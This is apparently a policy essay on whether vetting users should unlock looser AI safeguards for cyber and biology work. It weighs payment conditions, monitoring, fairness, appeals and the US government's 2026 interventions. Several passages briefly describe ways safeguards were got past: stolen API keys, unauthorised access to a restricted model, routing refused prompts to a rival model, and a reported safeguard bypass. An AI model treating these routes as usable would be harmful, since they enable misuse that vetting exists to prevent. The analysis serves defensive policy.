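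Vetting can help justify a looser safeguard because customers who pass it are less likely to be malicious. Once the provider has good evidence about a customer, it can charge the normal price for usage and put some of the profit towards free access for others, but the payment doesn't replace the evidence.

### When US law used wealth as a measure of competence

US investment law has faced a similar problem. A company that raises money privately can avoid many of the disclosures required in a public offering if it sells to "accredited investors". Under a 1982 rule, individuals could generally qualify with a net worth above $1 million or an income above $200,000 a year. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used wealth as a stand-in for financial competence, and also assumed that rich people could hire advisers and absorb the loss from a bad investment.

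Under the rule, an heir with $2 million and no interest in finance could invest, but a licensed stockbroker earning $90,000 might not qualify. In August 2020 the SEC let people with certain professional licences qualify, whatever their income or savings. It kept the wealth tests but accepted that wealth should not be the only way to show financial sophistication.

The old rule was still easier to defend than a wealth test for looser AI safeguards. A rich investor who makes a foolish choice mostly loses their own money, so it makes sense to ask whether they can afford the loss. When someone misuses an exploit, the loss falls mainly on the victims, and the attacker's savings don't make the attack less harmful. A rich attacker could pay compensation, but only if they were caught and money could repair the damage.

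The 2020 change is therefore a better model for AI companies than the original rule. A security certificate is direct evidence of skill, and a provider can check it whether or not a company backs the holder. It is weaker evidence of good character, so the provider still needs to impose duties on the holder and monitor their use.

### A test for payment conditions

A simple way to test a payment condition is to imagine a second applicant who has the same evidence and would accept the same duties but cannot pay. If this applicant would get a different answer to the same request, money is affecting the threshold. The reverse test is whether someone with money but no evidence would get the looser safeguard. The table applies both tests to four arrangements.

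| Arrangement | Money but no evidence | The same evidence but no money |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Defense Access | Standard safeguards | Can't apply from the Free plan |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue for individuals | Standard safeguards | Can't start the identity check |
| Anthropic's rare disease grants | No exemption on the strength of payment | May get credits and an exemption |
| Grok's image replies on X, 8–14 January | Could make the images | Refused |

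The Grok paywall was bought access, because a user needed only a subscription. The two cyber programs offer earned access but also require payment. They still fail the test, though payment is a much smaller obstacle than a background check or an accreditation would be for someone who lacks one.

Both companies could fix this cheaply by letting people apply from a free account and keeping approval in place when a subscription lapses. If they want a payment record, they could ask for a card without charging it, and accept a sponsor or other proof from people without a card. The approved bug hunter with no money might then get only a few answers a day from a smaller model, while a paying one gets hundreds from the best model available to individuals. Access would still be unequal, but if both sent the same request to the same model, they would get the same answer.

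## Does vetting keep dangerous help from the wrong people?

Granting access through vetting is safer than selling it only if the vetting works. No AI company appears to have published figures on whether it does. In most known incidents, people avoided the vetting by using somebody else's access.

### What would count as evidence

Comparing the rate of misuse among vetted users with the rate among everyone else would be the most obvious test, but the result would be hard to interpret. Vetted security testers send far more requests that look like attacks, and a provider may watch them more closely, so they could have a higher rate of detected misuse even if they were more honest. The number of attacks prevented would be a better measure, but no one can count the attacks that criminals would have carried out if they hadn't given up at the application form.

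False approvals are easier to measure. A provider could pay testers to apply with invented companies and borrowed passports, then publish the share who were approved.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None of the cases involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. This is encouraging but weak evidence for vetting, because Fable's users hadn't been vetted and only a few hundred organisations had access to Mythos. The report is also a selection of notable cases, so it can't be used to estimate how common misuse is.

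Guru, Moix and Klein's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. None of them had been through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which opened in mid-April 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), also a set of case studies, came out 20 days after OpenAI started its own program. The companies' system cards report tests of how models and classifiers respond to prompts, not of how well staff screen applicants.

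Even a clean record would be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If *n* approved users commit no misuse, the true misuse rate could plausibly still be as high as about 3/*n*, by a standard rule of thumb for 95% confidence. For 200 organisations, that is 1.5%. In the earlier worked example, the provider should help only if fewer than about one requester in 20,000 was malicious. To show that, it would need about 60,000 approved users with clean records, and would have to be sure it had missed no misuse.

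### How the wrong person gets access

Providers try to avoid approving the wrong people by checking ID documents, business registries and professional credentials. Criminals already know how to get around similar checks elsewhere. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that used automation to get past identity checks on exchanges and marketplaces and saved the verified accounts for later. The group also built lookalike verification sites that relayed victims to the real site. When a victim passed the real check, the group captured the verified session and the victim's documents.

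A record of finding security flaws is evidence of skill, but it also doesn't show what else the person does with those flaws. An attacker linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies it had broken into and extorted.

Around 19 August 2026, approved users lost access to OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, according to *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum. OpenAI replied that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", who would have to verify again. Several people said the new check rejected them, including one who had used Blue for more than a month.

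The incident shows that the process can go wrong, but OpenAI didn't say in its notice whether the fault let in people who should have failed, or whether anyone misused the access.

Approved users can also get more help than the provider intends. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) reports that in April, Claude gave an approved account help in a prohibited category.

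**Stolen accounts.** In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month, using stolen API keys throughout. The attacker's software rotated between keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners' normal use. In another case in the Anthropic report, ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks. Anthropic doesn't say that any of these keys had looser safeguards, but if one had, the thief would have got the looser safeguards without being vetted.

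Hardware sign-in keys and short-lived API keys are meant to stop this. Anthropic's seven-day limit would have cut the thief's three weeks of use to one, unless the thief could also steal the replacement key. That could happen, because Anthropic found malware that stayed on victims' devices and kept collecting new credentials.

**Shared or resold access.** Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they guessed where the model was located. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through one of its outside vendors, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026).

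The group that gained unauthorized access used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully, but the group bypassed that vetting. A more determined attacker later targeted about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed, according to Anthropic.

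Resellers are a more routine problem. One account in the Anthropic report served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. In about an hour, one customer used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account had a randomly generated email address and no sign of vetting. Seat limits and bans on passing access to customers are meant to prevent resale in the vetted cyber programs, but a company could still let outsiders use its seats.

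A person who passes vetting may later turn to crime. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Cybersecurity executive who helped hacking victims arrested on federal extortion charges*, reports that US authorities arrested a security executive in October 2026 who had built a career advising hacked organisations. The charges are unproven, and there is no known link to an AI access program. In an earlier case, an incident-response manager and a ransomware negotiator pleaded guilty in December 2025 to extorting US companies with ransomware. People with jobs like these could meet many of the requirements for looser cyber safeguards.

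Background checks are supposed to reduce this risk, but they cover only the past. In biology, even a perfect test of the applicant's intentions might not be enough. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Those researchers could have passed such a test by describing their work honestly, so a provider would have had to judge the institution as well as the scientist.

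### What banks' customer checks have achieved

Feldman and colleagues model their proposal on anti-money-laundering rules, which require banks to verify customers, monitor payments and report suspicious ones. They point out that payment systems handle enormous volumes despite these checks. This volume is good evidence that honest people can tolerate verification, but it doesn't show how much crime verification stops.

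The available estimates suggest that anti-money-laundering rules stop little criminal money. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of illicit flows, probably around 0.2%. Europol's *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) found that EU countries confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits. Ronald Pol, a policy researcher, concluded in 2020 that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs more than 100 times as much as authorities recover.

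These figures measure money recovered, not crime prevented, and some people may never have started a fraud because they couldn't bank the proceeds. The totals for criminal income are also rough guesses. But after decades of heavy spending, nobody has a reliable estimate of how many crimes the checks deter. AI companies could end up in the same position if they don't decide early what to measure.

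Monitoring is also expensive. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that in 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, at a cost of $2.4 billion. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports. The institute wants lighter rules, so it has an interest in showing waste. Reports that get no immediate follow-up may also still help a later investigation.

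The evidence on false approvals is better, because three political scientists tested for them. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up untraceable companies, and emailed about 3,700 firms that sell such companies in 182 countries. International standards require these firms to identify their customers. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), they report that in 48% of replies the firm didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for none at all. Firms were less likely to ask for certified documents when the customer offered to pay extra.

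That experiment is a useful model for AI access programs, and its result on extra payment is a good reason to keep sales staff out of approvals. The rest of the banking record applies less well to AI. A bank sees that $9,000 moved from one account to another but usually not why. An AI provider can read the request, and often the whole project around it, so its monitoring could be much more accurate. But banks can tolerate some failures, because one laundered payment does limited harm. A single pandemic started with an AI's help could do more harm than the checks had ever prevented.

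### The select agent program and the anthrax letters

The US select agent program controls who may work with dangerous pathogens and toxins such as anthrax and ricin. Laboratories must register, and the FBI checks each person who will have access. It looks for disqualifying facts such as a serious criminal conviction or links to terrorism. Since 2012, people who work with the most dangerous agents have also needed a suitability assessment and continuing checks afterwards.

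Much of this system is a response to the anthrax letters of September and October 2001, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist with a security clearance who had worked on anthrax vaccines at a US Army laboratory for years. Ivins died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from.

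If the FBI was right that Ivins was the attacker, he was the kind of person an access program would approve, with expertise, a respected employer and a legitimate project. A better check at the start might have helped, since a panel of mostly psychiatric experts concluded in 2011 that his mental health history should have ruled out a clearance and that officials could have found the relevant records. But Ivins kept working at the laboratory for years after the attacks and helped the investigators, so ordinary supervision didn't expose the crime.

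The case is good evidence that vetting can miss an insider, but one attack can't show how often this happens. The attack also came before the current FBI checks, so it doesn't show how well they work.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to detecting misuse. Bacteria multiply, so a scientist can take a tiny sample without leaving a gap in the inventory, but an AI provider can record every exchange. However, the select agent program covers only a few hundred laboratories, and an outsider would have to get into a guarded building, while a stolen AI account can be used from anywhere.

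### If another model will answer

A refusal prevents less harm if the person can get the same help elsewhere. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request to help write a grant application for research on chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. The researchers wanted to study changes that would make the virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. According to Anthropic, the platform's developer had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for prompts Claude would refuse.

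OpenAI found that attackers in other fields also combine models. But the model someone turns to after a refusal may be less useful. Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals, and Anthropic's safeguards confined the work to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest models. Anthropic estimates that most of the help was clerical. The benefit of a refusal is therefore the difference between the help the person wanted and the help they got instead.

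Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the provider's safeguards, limit how long that difference lasts. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. Its 2024 estimate, which used different methods, was about a year. In late 2026 open-weight models are still some months behind. These estimates are of general ability, so the lag in writing exploits or designing proteins could be quite different.

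Rivals can shorten the lag by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of doing this without permission, and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in the accusation. Its researchers also found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities even when the copied answers contain little about biology or hacking, and that the original model's safeguards don't carry over.

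This means that blocking exploit requests on a public model won't fully contain its abilities. Restricting access to the model may do more. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public couldn't use. Strong safeguards also helped. Zhipu, one of the seven companies, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, gave up, and moved to Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

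Vetting mainly delays attackers, so its value depends on what defenders do in the meantime. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan calls for getting the best cyber models to trusted defenders quickly, with stricter controls where the risk is higher. The argument is that flaws defenders have already fixed will stay fixed when attackers get an equally good model.

Suppose, for illustration, that defenders with early access repair 15% of the remaining flaws each month. They would have repaired 39% after three months and 86% after a year. A three-month lead would therefore be well worth having, but it would leave most of the flaws unrepaired. It would achieve much less if the defenders were still waiting for approval, or if their customers didn't install the repairs.

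### Which failures need monitoring

| Failure | What an identity check does | What monitoring can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken approval | Keeps out people who can't produce convincing evidence | Work that doesn't match the application |
| Stolen account | Nothing, because the real owner passed | A sudden change in location, hours or tasks |
| Shared or resold access | Makes each new account harder to get | Too much use, or too many unrelated projects |
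| Vetted person who turns | Deters some people and helps investigators find others | Gradual drift away from the declared work |

Identity checks are most useful against people who need many accounts or who return after a ban. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform in May, but the operator regained access within days and was soon using subscriptions under new identities. Alibaba's campaign used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at its peak. If each account had required a passport and a live selfie, the operators would have needed thousands of willing people or good forgeries. Anthropic can already require identity verification when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

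The check doesn't help once a thief controls an approved account, and it helps little against an approved user whose intentions change. The provider then has to look at what the account does. Guru and colleagues scored the 832 banned accounts for risk from 0 to 100 and found that technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28. The requests were more informative, as the 54 accounts that used Claude to move between computers inside a victim's network averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

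The study compared attackers only with each other, and an honest red team also moves between computers inside a network, though with the owner's permission. Providers could ask approved teams to register the systems they have permission to test, then look for attacks on anything else. Anthropic and OpenAI don't require this for each test. They may therefore notice a stranger using a red team's account, but will struggle to notice the team itself attacking someone who never hired it. A customer with zero data retention would be even harder to check.

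## Who is left out, who decides, and is that fair?

Vetting also turns away honest people. In the earlier worked example, the hypothetical check kept out 92 of the 100 malicious requesters and about 200,000 honest ones. AI companies don't publish such figures for their programs, but their rules show which honest people are likely to fail vetting.

### Honest people who can't qualify

Some people can't qualify because of where they live. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region and says it can't approve accounts for which the program is unavailable. An Anthropic program that gives researchers free credits barred applicants from countries including China, Russia and Iran, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program*. That program doesn't loosen safeguards.

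Others are left out because they lack the right kind of ID. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical, undamaged, government-issued photo ID that is in date. Anthropic accepts these from most countries but refuses temporary paper IDs, so someone waiting for a replacement driving licence may be unable to verify their identity until it arrives. It also refuses digital licences, even though the issuing authority signs them cryptographically, which should make them harder to forge than a plastic card. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official ID. Few of them do security work, but Anthropic also asks for ID in some routine account checks, so the problem could affect people outside that field.

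Identity checks are hardest on people who need anonymity. Many bug hunters work under a nickname, and Anthropic wants the name on an applicant's evidence to match the person it is verifying. Someone who has published findings under a pseudonym for ten years would have to reveal who they are for that work to count. That could be dangerous for someone who investigates spyware used by their own government. Persona would hold their ID, and Anthropic would keep their prompts and could be forced by a valid legal demand to hand over the verification data.

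People who work alone can get only part of what the programs offer. Anthropic limits individuals to Defense Access, however skilled they are. OpenAI opens its special access program for biology only to selected institutions with service agreements, which excludes independent biologists. Junior scientists also can't sign up for Anthropic's discounted science plan without the head of their research group, although that rule affects only the price.

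Anthropic's route for smaller firms requires a business registration at least a year old, so new companies have to wait. Suppose three experienced penetration testers, all with certificates, leave a large firm and register their own in September 2026. Their new firm has no accreditation or CVE credits, so they would have to wait until September 2027, although they are the same people doing the same work. They could get access sooner if they found a flaw and the CVE catalogue credited the new firm.

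OpenAI's security rules can also exclude people whose employer controls their account. Individuals need Advanced Account Security, which isn't available on company-managed accounts. A user who had been in the program since April describes this problem in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum. Support suggested switching from a work address to a personal one. The user opened a new account, completed the identity check and was told that OpenAI couldn't verify them or that the account was ineligible.

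### How to judge an exclusion

A program can exclude honest people without treating them unfairly, because no check is perfect. One standard of fairness is equal opportunity to qualify. Its weak form requires only that the same rules apply to everyone. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls defended a stronger form, under which people with the same ability and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever their starting place in society.

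A rule that accepts a recent CVE credit does fairly well on the stronger form, since anyone who can find a flaw can earn one. A rule that requires two certified testers does worse, because the course and exam for OSCP, a well-known certificate, cost more than $1,500 in 2025. That is a few days' income for some testers and several months' for others. The earlier test only checks whether two people with the same evidence get the same answer, so it would miss how much harder the evidence is for some people to get.

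A different objection is that it is unfair to judge individuals by group statistics. In 1976 the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. By the state's figures, police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of women. Young men were about 11 times as likely to be arrested, but 98% had not been, and the Court thought the link too weak to justify treating the sexes differently.

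Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, replied to this kind of objection in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) by arguing that almost every judgment about a person relies on a generalisation. Even judging someone competent because they hold a certificate relies on one. A provider that could never use statistics about groups couldn't vet anyone.

Benjamin Eidelson, in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), argues that treating people as individuals means giving reasonable weight to what they have done with their own lives. Unlike a birthplace, a testing record results from a person's choices. A provider could still consider nationality under this argument, but the argument counts against relying on nationality alone.

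Suppose, with invented figures, that one applicant in 1,000 from a certain country is malicious, compared with one in 10,000 elsewhere. For applicants from that country, passing a check that cuts the odds of malice tenfold brings those odds to 1 to 9,990. If the harm is 20,000 times the benefit, as before, the decision rule says the provider should still refuse them, although 999 in every 1,000 were honest before any check. A second independent check of the same quality would bring the odds down to 1 to 99,900, and the provider should then help. So even if the statistic is true, it supports asking for more evidence rather than refusing everyone from that country.

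A provider may have other reasons for a regional limit. It might be unable to reliably check documents from a country, or the law might forbid it to serve people there. A verified name also deters less misuse if the local police would ignore a report. These reasons would apply even if the country's residents were as honest as anyone else, so they avoid the objection to group statistics, though the limit is just as frustrating for the people who live there.

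Procedural fairness is about how decisions are made. Applicants should be able to read the criteria in advance, learn why they failed and ask someone to correct a mistake. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the US Supreme Court set out a test for how much procedure people are owed. Courts weigh what the person could lose, how likely a mistake is and how much an extra safeguard would help, and the government's interests, including cost.

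American constitutional rules on procedure bind the government and generally don't apply to private companies, though their test for how much process a person is owed is still useful here. Someone who fails vetting keeps access to the ordinary model, so they lose much less than someone whose disability payments are cut off. But a penetration tester whose competitors all have better tools could lose clients, and the loss grows as more of the profession relies on AI.

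### The people who bear the risk

A rejected applicant knows about the decision and can complain, but if an approved user later attacks a hospital, its patients will have had no say in the approval. They can object that fairness to applicants shouldn't put them at greater risk.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests that a risk to someone is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. This standard is more workable than a ban on ever exposing others to risk, which would rule out driving a car. Patients might accept a small chance that a criminal gets through vetting if the same program helps honest testers secure the hospital's software. They gain nothing from a program that approves unqualified people out of kindness.

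The standards therefore conflict whenever a fairer process lets in more attackers, as appeals can. In the worked example, about 200,000 honest people and 92 malicious ones fail the check. If they all appeal, and the reviewer approves half of the honest people and 5% of the malicious ones, about 100,000 honest people and four or five attackers get in. The ratio of attackers to honest people is then about 1 to 21,700, just inside the limit of 1 to 20,000, so the appeals are worthwhile. If the reviewer approves 10% of the malicious people instead, the ratio rises to about 1 to 10,900 and the appeals do more harm than good.

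With these figures, honest people have to be at least nine times as likely as malicious people to win an appeal. Reviewers probably won't achieve that by rereading the same form more sympathetically, but they might with new evidence, such as a client confirming by phone that the applicant has worked for them. A good appeals process would ask for such evidence.

Excessive strictness also harms third parties. If an access program rejects a volunteer who maintains software that hospitals use, flaws in that software stay unfixed for longer.

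### How the programs treat rejected applicants

The table compares the cyber programs on the main parts of procedural fairness.

| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak, for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Detailed lists of evidence, with no guarantee of approval | Clear rules on age, plan and account security, but not on the checks behind a verification result |
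| Explanation | An email with a decision or a request for more information | Support can't give details of the checks |
| Another attempt | After seven days | Only if the verification page offers one, apart from certain account problems |
| Correcting a mistake | A new application, with a help form for failed ID checks and an appeal form for banned accounts | Support handles technical problems but can't override a decision |
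| Losing access | At Anthropic's sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies | A notice says which requirement changed, if the plan or security settings no longer qualify |

Anthropic does better on published criteria. The three testers in the new firm can see what they lack and when they will have it. They can also download their application, which should help them improve the next one. Anthropic's terms for withdrawing access are less generous. It can withdraw access at its discretion only when it sees a violation, but it also decides whether there was one, and its guide doesn't include a promise of a warning or a chance to respond first. Losing access without notice in the middle of a job could do a red team more harm than never having had it.

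Letting people reapply every week helps honest applicants but weakens security. In the worked example, 8% of malicious people pass the check. If each application had the same independent chance, about 49% of them would have passed after eight attempts and 53% after nine. By then, nearly every honest person would have passed too, so the check would no longer halve the odds that someone who passes is malicious, and in this example it would stop being worthwhile. A persistent attacker could apply for the ninth time eight weeks after the first. The chances aren't independent if reviewers compare each application with the earlier ones, so Anthropic should keep those records and look for applicants whose stories change from week to week.

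OpenAI has the opposite problem. A second forum user in the same thread had an eligible account, completed Persona's form and still failed. The user asked only for someone to check that OpenAI had recorded Persona's result correctly. According to the user, several support agents replied that they couldn't override results, disclose reasons or offer an appeal, none of which the user had requested. Only the user's side is available, and Persona may well have rejected the documents. But OpenAI had already admitted that an error in its verification process had affected some accounts, so the request was reasonable.

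Providers have good reasons to keep some explanations secret. An explanation can help forgers. It can also reveal to a suspect that the provider has linked them to a banned account, and the suspect can then start again with a new identity. US rules similarly forbid banks from telling customers that they have filed a report of suspicious activity.

These reasons don't apply to every explanation. Anthropic lists common causes of a failed ID check, including blurry photos, expired documents and incorrect registration numbers. Telling an applicant which of these applied would usually help an attacker very little. Checking that two computer systems recorded the same result reveals even less.

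Courts have dealt with the same problem in national-security cases. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell its wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that the government had to show Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but could keep the classified evidence secret. AI companies could similarly explain ordinary failures but withhold signs of fraud. When they withhold the reason, a reviewer who took no part in the first decision could look at the whole file.

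### Who should decide?

The company that runs the model knows the most about what it can do and how people misuse it, and can change the rules within days of a new release. But the company bears little of the harm if it approves the wrong person, and it has little reason to spend time on applicants who bring in little revenue. If review costs $60 an hour, spending an hour on an applicant with a $20 monthly plan uses up three months of their payments.

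OpenAI would rather rely on automated checks than decide centrally who gets access. Automation can make decisions more consistent, but someone still has to choose which evidence counts. An applicant who fails an automated check may also be unable to reach anyone who can examine the result.

The applicant's institution could decide instead, as in the "Know Your Scientist" proposal, but this suits independent researchers least.

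A professional body is more promising for security work. Medical boards set entry standards, hear complaints and remove doctors who behave badly. A similar body for penetration testers could issue a portable credential, so that testers wouldn't have to apply to each AI company separately. It could also judge a tester's record without revealing their name to the AI company. That would help the spyware researcher, as long as the body could identify the person if there were evidence of an attack. But established testers might run the body and would benefit from keeping newcomers out, so it would need members from outside the profession.

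Governments have courts, elections and public rules, which no other decision-maker can fully replace. They also have political interests, and the US government's actions in 2026 show how both affect access.

### The US government's part

Anthropic works with the US government to review applications for Specialized Access, its highest cyber tier, but doesn't explain in its guide which agency takes part or whether officials can veto an application. This review could be awkward for a foreign company that tests its own country's power grid, because the company would have to describe that work in a process that involves American officials.

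R&D World reports that the government also helped develop Anthropic's biology program, which began by invitation only. The public knows much less about how officials influence the program's decisions, including those on High-risk Use grants, than about the evidence a penetration tester needs.

In spring 2026, the White House also tried to limit the size of a program by opposing Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more companies, for a total of around 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials worried about security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). About a month later, the company announced a larger expansion, to roughly 200 organisations.

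The most drastic intervention came in June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account:

- **9 June:** Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners.
- **12 June:** The government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.
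- **26 June:** The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again.
- **30 June:** The government lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the June 26 approval covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, and that the ban would also have applied to Anthropic's foreign employees.

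The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way to get past Fable's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. If so, the bypass did little extra harm. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, but it also reports that Commerce Department researchers tested the safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

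The order was a very crude way to judge individuals. It barred a Canadian engineer protecting a hospital in Ohio from using the public model, but would have allowed an unvetted American to use it if Anthropic had been able to tell Americans from foreigners. The government was probably worried about hostile states rather than individual users, but a citizenship rule is a poor way to stop a state that can use an American's stolen account.

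The order also did badly on procedure because it took effect immediately, leaving customers no time to prepare. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes widespread frustration in the security and technology industries. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to check users' nationality. Such controls would make honest people pass another document check before they could use the models.

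The settlement also left Fable's users with a lower refusal threshold. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government to restore access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

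### What public licensing would change

After the controls ended, Anthropic called for regulation that applies equally to all leading developers, with a lasting and transparent process for government involvement in releases. Such a law could also state which users qualify for looser safeguards and give users a right of appeal.

The US already licenses access to dangerous pathogens through its select agent program, which publishes the grounds for refusing a scientist and lets the scientist appeal in writing. But the same law automatically bars citizens of countries that the US lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. Public licensing can therefore exclude people by group more bluntly than a company would.

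Applicants for export licences have weaker protection. The Commerce Department normally has to tell an applicant that it intends to refuse a licence and explain why, as far as national security permits, and the applicant has 20 days to respond. But Congress has exempted most of these decisions from the usual court review.

A government can also prohibit an activity instead of choosing between people. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) defines the most dangerous kinds of biology research and bars federal funding for them. It states that such research shouldn't happen under any circumstances, at home or abroad. The funding ban treats a famous professor and an unknown postdoc alike, as a universal prohibition does in an access program. The difficult question is then which research to ban, and a government could ban a field for political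 reasons.

Some proposals divide the power. NIH's *Request for Comment* proposes that federal bodies and local institutions share oversight of research with biohazards. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* discusses a 2024 bill that would have created a Life Sciences Research Security Board. A president would find it harder, though not impossible, to control a board with its own staff and fixed terms than an ordinary department office.

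Political control is a serious concern here. The government that restricted Fable in June had also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop two limits on military use. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to avoid another fight. An agency that licensed every user could also put pressure on Anthropic's customers.

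The best arrangement would probably be for legislation to set the broad criteria and the right to an explanation, for companies to make the first decision using evidence from institutions and professional bodies, and for an independent panel to hear appeals. The panel could be small because it wouldn't examine every application. A company could still block an account immediately if it saw an attack. This would be slower and more expensive than the present system, which is a reason to use it only for access to the more dangerous capabilities.

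### Do the first customers get an unfair lead?

Project Glasswing's first members included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike, according to Fortune (2026). These companies were already among the most powerful in their industries. Axios argued in June that access to models had become a source of competitive advantage in cybersecurity, alongside talent and data. By then, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

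It made sense to begin with large companies because a repair by a supplier like Microsoft protects so many people. But that justifies letting a company fix its own software better than it justifies letting it develop products to sell. A start-up that competes with CrowdStrike couldn't apply for Mythos until 6 October, six months after Glasswing began. In that time, a company with access could learn to use the model well and win customers who might not switch later.

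The entry criteria could extend the lead of firms that already have a better model, since they can find more flaws and so earn more of the CVE credits that count as evidence in an application for Red Team Access. Anthropic limits this advantage by accepting a single recent credit, so a firm with 500 has no formal advantage over a firm with one. A newcomer can also look for flaws with the public models, though they provide less help.

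Anthropic's main answer to this worry is that it has widened access, first by expanding Glasswing and then by opening applications to security firms and individuals. It said in June that maintainers of critical open-source software would be among its priorities for the next expansion, and its fund for open-source security followed in August. OpenAI also set out in April to admit many more people. These substantial changes make it hard to argue that either company wants to keep its best tools for a few large customers.

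They don't remove the advantage completely, because it can return with each new model, as OpenAI's limits on Astra and GPT-6 Cyber show. A large company that already has approval can start using a new model while a small one is still waiting for an answer.

Nobody has yet measured how much early access to restricted models affects competition, though Axios listed it as something to watch. A fair test would compare firms that got early access with similar firms that applied and had to wait. In the meantime, providers could reduce the risk by announcing when each restricted model will open to other applicants and by reserving some early places for small firms and open-source maintainers.

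Competition between AI companies also protects applicants, because someone OpenAI rejects can still apply to Anthropic. The shared lists of banned users in the "Know Your Scientist" proposal would weaken that protection, because a single mistake could exclude an honest person from every provider. Providers should therefore tell anyone they add to a list and give them a way to appeal.
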